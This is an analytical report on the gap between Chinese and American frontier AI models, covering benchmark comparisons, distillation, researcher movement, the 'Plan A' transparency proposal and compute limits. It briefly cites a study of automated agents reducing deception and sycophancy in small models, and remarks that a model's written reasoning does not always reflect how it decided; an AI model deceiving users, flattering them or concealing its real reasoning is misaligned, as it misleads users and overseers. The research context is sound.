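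$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The evaluator looks for the values that best fit all the observed results. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the method also estimates how hard each task is.

Epoch AI builds its capability index in a similar way. To compare open models with closed ones, it took the best open model available on each day of the first five months of 2026 and compared it with the frontier's past scores. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with Epoch AI finding lags ranging from four to 14 months.

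Converting a gap in scores into months is imprecise, and the choice of method alone can change the estimated lag by about three months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on the index since September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would equal nearly seven months, whereas the comparison of dates gave four.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

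DeepSeek's own results were much more favourable, putting V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two American models that were only about two months old. CAISI's scores, in per cent, suggest why the two sets of results differ.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
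| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (CAISI's private programming test) | 78 | 60 | 44 |

V4 nearly matches Opus 4.6 in science and beats it in mathematics, but falls well behind on the last three tests, none of which DeepSeek had reported. This may be because developers tune their models to well-known public benchmarks, or because the answers end up in the training data, neither of which is easy with a private test. But V4 may also be weaker at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, and the science and mathematics tests are now so easy for the best models that they can't show much of a gap. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

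Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a somewhat smaller gap. According to NDTV, it found that V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and several commentators concluded that the lag had nearly disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, as reported in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, launched a week earlier, on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched five weeks earlier, on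 12.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) converted these results into months. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary score for Epoch's index. scaling01 trusts the second figure more, because the first index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which developers can train for directly. The second figure is still rough, because the margin of error on K3's score covered about 4 points, or nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the lag had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

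The lag also varies by skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, with 41 software flaws, K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

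These figures compare K3 with models that anyone can use. Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its employees had had access to a version since February. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after its April release, and that Chinese models as a group would need 11 months on their longer trend. An American laboratory that uses a model internally before releasing it is further ahead than public comparisons suggest. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too. But scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were delaying releases because of legal uncertainty over dangerous capabilities, and if so, Chinese developers have had less reason to hold models back.

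Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a score of 46 to 47 on the same index, about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis had probably revised the index in between, since a finished model does not get worse. If the revision made the tests harder, the wider gap fits what CAISI found with V4.

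Some news reports give the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured a record low of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. These percentages are a poor measure of how many months the follower lags. When every good model scores above 90 per cent on a test, the difference between their scores has to be small, even if the follower is as many months behind as before.

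The broad tests suggest that in 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best publicly released American models, and further behind the models American laboratories had in-house. The six months in the earlier examples is therefore a fair round number, though in late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

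According to scaling01's estimates, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year on Epoch's index and Z.ai 16.2, while OpenAI was gaining 14.3 and Anthropic 18, or 25 counting Mythos Preview. To judge how much of the Chinese developers' speed is their own, and so how long they would take to catch up, we need to look at their researchers and at what reaches them from abroad.

### The researchers

Even Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter controls on them, calls their talent "world-class" in its *2028* (2026). The share of Chinese researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026). Many of these researchers build their careers abroad, so the figure reflects the pool of Chinese talent more than the workforce in China. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions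 tend to stay there, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

China trains many strong researchers but loses some of the best to American laboratories, probably in part because of pay. A junior researcher at DeepSeek earns roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while one at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. American companies can also offer researchers more chips.

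Researchers in China have done original work, much of it aimed at getting more out of limited compute. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute, and MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. With DeepSeek's later "sparse attention", a model compares each part of a text with only the relevant other parts instead of all of them. Moonshot designed a different way of handling texts of up to a million tokens (word fragments). Chan told Congress that American researchers recognise such work as genuine innovation.

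This record makes it harder to believe that Chinese developers' own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace, as in Gan's calibration. Still, OpenAI and Google developed the most important advances of recent years, which Epoch AI lists as modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Publishing an efficiency trick also reduces the advantage it gives its inventor, because the leader can then use it too.

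Foreign companies also use the finished models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, and according to Chan, developers now build more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. This is good evidence that Chinese models offer quality at a low price, but customer service does not require frontier models.

China also has many capable developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. When CAISI (2025) tested an earlier Moonshot model, it noted that more and more Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. Many teams can try to reproduce an American advance, and the first to succeed can teach the rest. But they have to share the available chips, which leaves fewer for each team.

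### Papers, open models and people who move

Published research is the oldest way for know-how to reach a follower, and Chinese and American AI developers read each other's papers. Many Chinese companies have also released their models' weights with detailed technical reports, so an advance at one of them soon reaches its rivals. Z.ai, for instance, adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. Chinese AI companies have been more open than the Italian firms that kept what they had learned in America to themselves, although Alibaba now keeps its best models closed.

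Chinese developers at present gain little from American open-weight models, because the best open models are mostly Chinese. In its data comparing open and closed models, Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of about 152, against 141 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025. Meta once championed open models in America but has been moving away from them. A Chinese laboratory can still learn from the design of a weaker American model, but it can't reach the frontier by copying one.

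Researchers who change jobs can carry much more recent knowledge. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that an algorithmic secret is often only a few sentences long, and sometimes just one (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Such secrets frequently pass between companies, and between countries, when people who know them move. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmakers owed a great deal to engineers who came home from America. If most Chinese AI researchers stay in the United States, fewer people will bring knowledge back this way than did in the chip industry. But one returning researcher who knows the right secret might save a laboratory months of experiments.

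Theft is harder to judge. Toner describes three cases. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer, of stealing confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. These cases show that outsiders can get secret know-how, but not that it improved any Chinese model. There may also be thefts that nobody has discovered.

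### Reproducing an advance after its announcement

AI researchers have sometimes built their own version of a system from little more than its announcement, which nobody could do with the TEA laser. For example, outsiders knew the broad outline of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but not the details of its architecture or training. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which they published on the same day that DeepMind published the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a common measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took roughly half as much compute.

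The academics got close, but the last 10 points may have depended on the details they lacked. The case also concerns proteins, where a university could afford the compute. A frontier language model costs far more to train, so each failed attempt to reproduce one also costs more.

Reasoning models are a better guide to the Chinese case. OpenAI introduced the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning. OpenAI kept the method secret, but four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI's index ranks R1 above o1-mini and below the full version of o1, which had come out in December. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Several other laboratories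 also had reasoning models within months, and an Epoch writer had heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method.

Even if OpenAI had explained everything on the day of its announcement, DeepSeek would still have had to prepare and train R1. If that took three months, Epoch AI's illustrative length for a training run, full instructions would have saved about one month. If it took one month, they could have saved up to three. DeepSeek may also have been working on something similar before September. But OpenAI must have known the method for some time before announcing it. A rival with continuous access to OpenAI's research could have started on the day of the discovery, and that head start might have been worth more than the instructions.

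Reasoning models may also have been unusually easy to reproduce. The basic idea is simple, anyone could pay to use o1 and observe what it did, and the value was so obvious that every laboratory put its best people on it. Developers never announce many smaller improvements, and rivals can't detect them in a finished model. The four-month record is probably weak evidence of how quickly rivals reproduce those improvements.

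Copying also does not replace a follower's own research. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models. Either the companies are looking for improvements of their own, or they need many experiments to work out how others achieved theirs. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, but only the second kind of experiment would become unnecessary if the leader shared its research.

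### Distillation

Companies routinely use distillation, or training one model on a stronger one's outputs, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Google's Flash models, for example, come from its larger Gemini models. American companies forbid customers to distill their models into competing products, but Chinese developers have done so on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Toner cites these figures as the most detailed so far. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

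MiniMax alone accounted for at least 10 million of the exchanges. If each contained about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the total was about 100 billion. DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of R1's ability to smaller models, so the volume was more than large enough to be useful. Anthropic is an interested party, and its count depends on how it distinguished distillation from ordinary use. But volume would not have limited the benefit even if the true number were half as large.

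How much ability transfers depends on the skill and on the size of the receiving model. Epoch AI compares R1 with four smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Size is the number of weights a model uses for each token, and scores are percentages.

| Model | Active weights | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 94.3 | 62.1 |
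| Distilled | 14 billion | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The model with 7 billion active weights scored nearly as high as R1 on the mathematics test but almost a third lower in science, which requires more factual knowledge. Someone who looked only at mathematics would greatly overestimate what distillation can do.

Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs across a broad range of skills by several times, but probably not by ten times, which is about how far behind the developers it calls "compute-poor" are. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed similar models while using a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of several things its developers did differently. OpenAI's small models appear to have several times fewer weights than the large ones they come from,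 and people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only 56 per cent of the time. But the small models do noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge, and the preference for GPT-5 may have been slight because the questions were easy.

Distillation has other limits. A model that learns from a stronger one's answers may do well on familiar benchmarks and less well elsewhere, which could partly explain V4's uneven results. To get strong reasoning, the follower still needs reinforcement learning and collections of tasks for it. A follower can also distil only a model it can use, so it could not learn from Mythos Preview this way while Anthropic kept that model to itself and a few partners.

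Experts disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Anthropic lists it with talent and gaps in the export controls as a main reason Chinese models are so close. Toner thinks it clearly helps but is unlikely to be the primary factor. It can speed up or replace some phases of training, mostly by supplying data. Chan also thinks it cannot fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese developers have published so much original work. scaling01 suspected distillation after noticing that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Other explanations are at least as good, because catching up is easier than leading and the comparison used the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

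Toner's view seems the most plausible, partly because R1 appeared so soon after o1. Distillation supplies examples of what a good model does, but a developer needs a sound training method of its own to turn them into a model close to the frontier. Chinese developers evidently have such methods already, and the leader's research would improve them.

The benefits of shared research and distillation would overlap. A laboratory that knew how Anthropic prepares its training data would need Claude's answers less. The value of sharing therefore depends on whether American companies stop distillation. If they do, Chinese developers will probably fall further behind at first, and the leader's research would then be worth more to them because it would also replace what they had learned through distillation.

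## What a frontier AI laboratory knows and how much of it could be shared

A frontier laboratory knows more than the one-sentence secrets that Toner described to senators. Its staff also know how to clean trillions of words of text, build tasks for reinforcement learning and keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. A follower could use some of this know-how as soon as the laboratory opened its files, but other parts would be of little use without much more work or the people who produced them.

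### Kinds of know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, counts techniques for pre-training, later training and running finished models as algorithmic insights, but not chips, raw data or model weights. An insight may be a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain or a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. Many exist at once in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed them.

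A simple insight can be as valuable as a complex one. Experts at a RAND workshop said the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Architectures and training recipes are the easiest to pass on, because a competent team can run the leader's code and check whether it gets the same result. Working code also contains every detail needed to run it, unlike the circuit diagram for the TEA laser, which left out details needed to build one.

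But famous designs may account for a fairly small share of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer, have improved efficiency perhaps tenfold. If total efficiency tripled every year, it would have grown more than 6,000-fold in eight years, and a tenfold gain would be only about a quarter of that on a logarithmic scale. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* attributes most of the progress to better training data. It points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's much older Llama 2, though their architectures are nearly the same. Reinforcement learning must explain some of that difference too.

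A method for cleaning text is as easy to transfer as any other code. A follower that received the cleaned text, or the libraries of tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, could also start using them at once with little explanation. But these are expensive to build, and a laboratory can publish its methods without releasing them.

Negative results are easy to share if somebody has recorded them. Laboratories rarely publish them, though DeepSeek's paper on R1 described two approaches that had failed. Such a list can save a follower months of chip time, much as the Soviet bomb team saved effort by avoiding false trails. It can also mislead, because a laboratory with different data might succeed with an approach on the list. DeepSeek itself warned that its failures did not prove the approaches unworkable.

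Knowing how to fit software to hardware is harder to transfer because the follower may have different hardware. RAND's examples include code that rearranges a model's calculations so the chip reads and writes its memory less often. Engineers tune such code to a particular chip, so a Chinese laboratory that trained on Huawei chips could learn the idea from code for Nvidia chips but would have to write and test much of its own version.

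Running a large cluster takes experience as well as software. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It still kept the run going more than 90 per cent of the time, and it published a good deal about how it did so. A follower could reuse the tools for finding faults, but its own chips and cables would fail in other ways. Some American companies struggle with this too. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble with communication delays and mismatched chips when it connected one of its data centres to the others. SpaceX rented that site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

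Research judgment is probably the hardest kind of knowledge to hand over. A record of senior researchers' past decisions would show what they chose but often not why. Newcomers to the nuclear weapons laboratories took about five years to become useful. AI researchers may learn faster, because they can run an experiment in days rather than wait for a nuclear test.

The receiver's resources matter for every kind of know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer that obtained the technique before its publication could have improved every model it trained from then on, but only if it had enough compute, data and engineers.

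### What Plan A would open

The AI Futures Project calls the agreement described in *AI 2040* "Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan's central idea is "total research transparency", which would let the public see nearly everything AI researchers can see.

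Companies would train models and run experiments in special research data centres, with American and Chinese monitoring. Code, prompts, results and the written reasoning of AI models would go into an internal database. Anyone could request material from it, or ask an AI model to search it and write a summary. A free public archive would keep a copy of whatever left the data centre. Outsiders could also buy compute in these data centres and run experiments on partly trained models, as the company's own researchers do. Model weights, some data sets and some training settings would stay in a separate database that nobody, including the company's staff, could look into.

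Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte a second would help protect a model's weights. At that speed, a million lines of code could be copied out in less than a minute, but a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take nearly 12 days, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens about two years. The limit would keep most of the data inside but hardly slow the spread of ideas.

Outsiders see far less today, even when companies cooperate with them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently questioned several developers about the risk of losing control of AI. Planned Obsolescence, whose author works for METR, explains that each question needed an obvious connection to that risk, so METR could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail".

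The AI Futures Project also considered two less open arrangements. In "filtered transparency", research takes place inside a secure boundary, where auditors from both countries can inspect it. Redacted reports and researchers can leave, and the researchers remember what they have learned. In "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors would have to stay inside without communicating, and only finished models would leave, for the data centres that serve customers.

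| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Yearly efficiency gain passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | about 67% | 2.1 times |
| Filtered transparency | about 47% | 1.7 times |
| Algorithmic security | about 14% | 1.2 times |

The shares are the AI Futures Project's rough guesses. The last column shows what they would mean if algorithmic progress tripled efficiency every year and the shares applied on a logarithmic scale.

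The guesses depend mainly on what algorithmic progress consists of. Under total transparency, improvements to an architecture would become public, but large improvements to data would mostly stay inside. A share of 67 per cent therefore implies that about a third of progress is of the kind that would stay inside. Nobody has measured this division. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists even the pace of improvement in post-training as an open problem. The AI Futures Project says that its members are not security experts and that it would like specialists to make their own forecasts, including how long the leaks would take. Timing could matter as much as the share, because some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them.

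The guesses were also made for a somewhat different purpose, to show how much a covert project could pick up from outside. A Chinese company that took part openly could run its own experiments in the research data centres, so it would probably learn more than 67 per cent. But Chinese developers already learn a great deal through papers, job changes and distillation. If half of American algorithmic progress reaches them anyway, a share of 67 per cent would add only 17 percentage points.

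Some of the plan's critics would consider the 67 per cent too high, and others too low. Anyone who thinks that progress comes mostly from data should expect a smaller share to leak. One commenter thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depended on scale, which would make much of what leaked useless to a small project. Another feared that open research would eventually reveal a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. No government could take such a method back, so this critic wanted access limited to researchers with security clearances.

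Plan A would regulate what companies may research, so that most improvement comes from compute instead of new algorithms. One of the plan's developers points out in *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The plan's team is still very uncertain about covert projects, and its members had different intuitions about them.

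Another critic welcomed public knowledge of how companies train their models, but doubted that China would accept such an invasive agreement when it was only about eight months behind. The AI Futures Project conceded that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but said it would strengthen America's.

Openness would also slow the leader, because a company that has to share every discovery has less reason to look for new ones. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage. In the catch-up equation, diffusion ($d$) would rise and the leader's speed ($v$) would fall, and both changes shrink the gap. A historical comparison that looked only at what the follower received would miss the leader's slowdown.

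### What xAI and Meta gained by hiring

If much of a laboratory's know-how is in its people, a follower might gain more from hiring them than from reading its files. xAI and Meta have both tried such hiring, with plenty of chips and without being constrained by export controls.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with a team that, according to Intelligibberish's *xAI 'Wasn't Built Right'* (2026), came largely from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The next year xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips. In July 2025 its Grok 4 model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, with 73 points against 70 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. xAI had reached the frontier in about two years, whereas Samsung took nine to overtake the leaders in memory chips.

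The success did not last. In March 2026 Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). All his co-founders had left by the end of that month (The Next Web, 2026). Musk admitted that Grok trailed its rivals in programming and said he hoped to close the gap by mid-year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. In August SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, finished buying the programming company Cursor for $60 billion. Pearl's *Not 'Used to Losing'* (2026) describes the purchase as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. But in November Musk told staff that the company was falling behind in AI, according to a New York Times report relayed in Faisal's *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026).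 By then SpaceX was renting compute to Anthropic and Google.

A chip shortage can hardly explain why xAI fell behind. Its history resembles the single disclosure in the catch-up equation, because the founding team brought what the leaders knew in 2023 and that knowledge went out of date. But the merger also disrupted the company, and competition shifted towards programming agents, which need large collections of training tasks. The founders' departure may have been a result of the company's struggles rather than their cause. Grok 4's lead was also only three points, on an index that rewards models tuned to public tests.

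Meta fell behind despite having capable staff, long experience of training large models, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips and access to the published literature. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were disappointing. The version that did well in a popular public ranking was not the one people could download, and Meta postponed the largest model. DeepSeek had already published detailed reports on V3 and R1, but perhaps too late to help much with Llama 4.

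In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. A new laboratory under Wang recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Next Web cites reports of pay packages at Meta of up to $300 million over four years. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 18 for Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the leading models. Meta said it could now match Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute.

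Efficiency usually triples each year, so a tenfold gain takes about two years, and Meta moved about twice as fast as the field. Some of this gain should have come with Llama 4. The scores also exaggerate the improvement, because Muse Spark reasons at length before answering and Maverick did not. Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in 2025, and a new organisation replaced much of the old one. Still, Meta already had plenty of chips when it failed, so better know-how probably explains a good part of the recovery.

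Neither company had its rivals' complete files, so it is unclear whether files alone would have worked as well as people. A Chinese developer would find it hard to copy Meta's approach because of the difference in pay and because many Chinese researchers stay in America. Joint work might be a substitute. Plan A's Chinese auditors might learn more inside an American data centre than a reader of the public archive would, if they were trained researchers and could ask questions.

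### Whether AI agents can replace the teacher

A follower could also ask AI agents its questions. These are models that carry out long tasks on their own, and they can read an entire codebase, answer questions at any hour and run experiments. Readers of even the most thorough article on the TEA laser still had to telephone its authors, but an agent with the leader's code and some compute could often test whether a setting mattered.

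There is good evidence that AI agents can do research when they can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced these failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

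Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models compare 92 pairs of safety research proposals and choose one from each. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually give a score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the newer models may be no worse than the earlier one, but none came close to the human figure.

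Reproducing a leader's training recipe is more like the first task than the second. The follower knows what result to expect and can measure how far it falls short of the leader's scaling curves. Agents could therefore be very useful for rewriting code for different chips or finding out why a training run does worse than it should. They would help less in choosing which of several hundred disclosed techniques to try first, or in deciding what to do once there is nothing left to copy. In the catch-up equation, agents would raise diffusion more than they would raise the follower's own research, and it is the follower's own research that limits the last part of the catch-up. The follower also needs chips to run the agents, and the leader has agents too.

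Agents may also make a laboratory's know-how easier to share. Researchers who abandon an experiment often do not write down why. An agent leaves a record of its code, its commands and much of its reasoning, all of which Plan A would put in the database. The more research a laboratory gives to agents, the more of its know-how will exist in writing. The record would still have gaps, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision, and the people who direct the agents do not write down all of their own reasoning.

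## How chips limit what shared know-how can do

A follower would have to run whatever it learned from the leader's files on its own chips. If a method doubles efficiency, a laboratory with 1,000 chips gains the equivalent of 1,000 more, while one with 100,000 gains the equivalent of 100,000 more. Once both use the method, the larger laboratory still has a hundred times the effective compute of the smaller one. Sharing can therefore remove only the part of the gap that comes from the leader's better methods.

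Chips also limit how fast a laboratory finds new methods, because testing them takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that never directly fed into a public product, and the ratio is similar at some Chinese companies. It is unclear how far good researchers can make up for a lack of experimental compute, since the one study the paper cites on this was inconclusive. If Gan is right that doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research about a third as fast as the leader.

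Know-how can replace some chips because experiments use a large share of compute. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and each spends 90 per cent of its compute on experiments and the rest on final training. If the leader's results let the follower cancel half of its experiments, the follower could put 55 per cent of its compute into final training instead of 10. Its final run would grow from a tenth the size of the leader's to more than half.

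This is an optimistic case. The follower would still have to adapt the leader's methods to its own data and hardware. A final run also needs many chips in one place, whereas experiments can be small and spread across sites. And a follower that cut its experiments too far would stop making discoveries of its own.

### Compute and efficiency in 809 models

The best evidence on how much compute matters compared with know-how comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated the equation

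$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

- $y_i$ is model $i$'s score, adjusted for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 per cent.
- $C_i$ is the model's training compute.
- $\delta_t$ is the efficiency that all developers gained by period $t$, for example from published methods.
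- $\nu_j$ is the lasting advantage of developer $j$, the "secret sauce" of the title.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever is peculiar to the model.

Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. A model that scores 85 per cent would score about 71 per cent with a tenth of the compute.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model at the start of the period they studied was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30 per cent, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 85 per cent. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which by itself would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, but the actual rise was 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which subtracted 1.3.

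Know-how matters much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for an adjusted score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold in about two years, with shared progress and developers' private methods contributing about equally. Microsoft, the extreme case, achieved what small developers would have needed 60 times as much compute to achieve. Some of this advantage may come from distillation, which the equation includes in a developer's know-how. Even within the same developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date.

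The published coefficients also imply, by a rough comparison, that the American leader OpenAI used its compute between 1.9 and 4.6 times as efficiently as the Chinese follower DeepSeek, depending on which models the regression includes. The true figure could easily lie outside this range, because the study relies on an outsider's guesses about OpenAI's unpublished training compute. The margin of error is wide enough that OpenAI may have had no advantage.

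The study has other limits. It relies mainly on one benchmark, although the results for a mathematics test were similar. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. When the researchers included the ten they had found, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. The equation counts only the compute used in the training run, so it leaves out the compute used for earlier experiments and for answering questions.

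The figure of 10 to 20 per cent also understates what know-how contributes at the frontier, because using 5,000 times as much compute is itself a skill. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined a typical model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public data set from each year. At a small scale, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs only 3.7-fold. But the experimenters thought the main value of the designs was to make larger runs possible, since training tends to become unstable or run out of memory as models grow. If a method lets a laboratory train successfully on ten times as many chips, the equation counts the gain as compute.

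A follower has less use for such methods while it is short of chips. The finding that compute dominates at the frontier is therefore a reasonably good guide to what shared know-how could do for China, even though it understates what know-how did for the leaders.

### Ideas that work better at scale

Some ideas save a larger share of compute the more compute a laboratory has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most other improvements they tested saved a small share of compute, which was about the same at every size.

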